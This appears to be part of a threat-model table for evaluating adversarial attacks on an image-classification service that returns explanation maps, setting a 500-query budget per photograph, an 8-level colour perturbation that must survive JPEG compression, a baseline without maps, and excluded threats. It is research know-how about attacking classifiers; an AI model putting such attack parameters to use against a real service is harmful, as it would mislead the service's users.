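| 6. Query budget | The attacker may send 500 requests per photograph from one account and can choose each request based on earlier answers. Each request causes one forward and one backward pass and returns a label, two probabilities and 49 map values. |
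| 7. Permitted change | The attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. The service compresses each upload as a JPEG before classifying it, and the attack has to work after compression. |
| Matched baseline | The same attacker uses the same photographs, source model, search method and 500 requests, but the responses contain no map. The evaluation still calculates the maps to check whether the attack succeeded. |
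| Not covered | Employees of the company who can read or alter the model, attackers with several accounts, poisoned training data, and theft of stored reports. |
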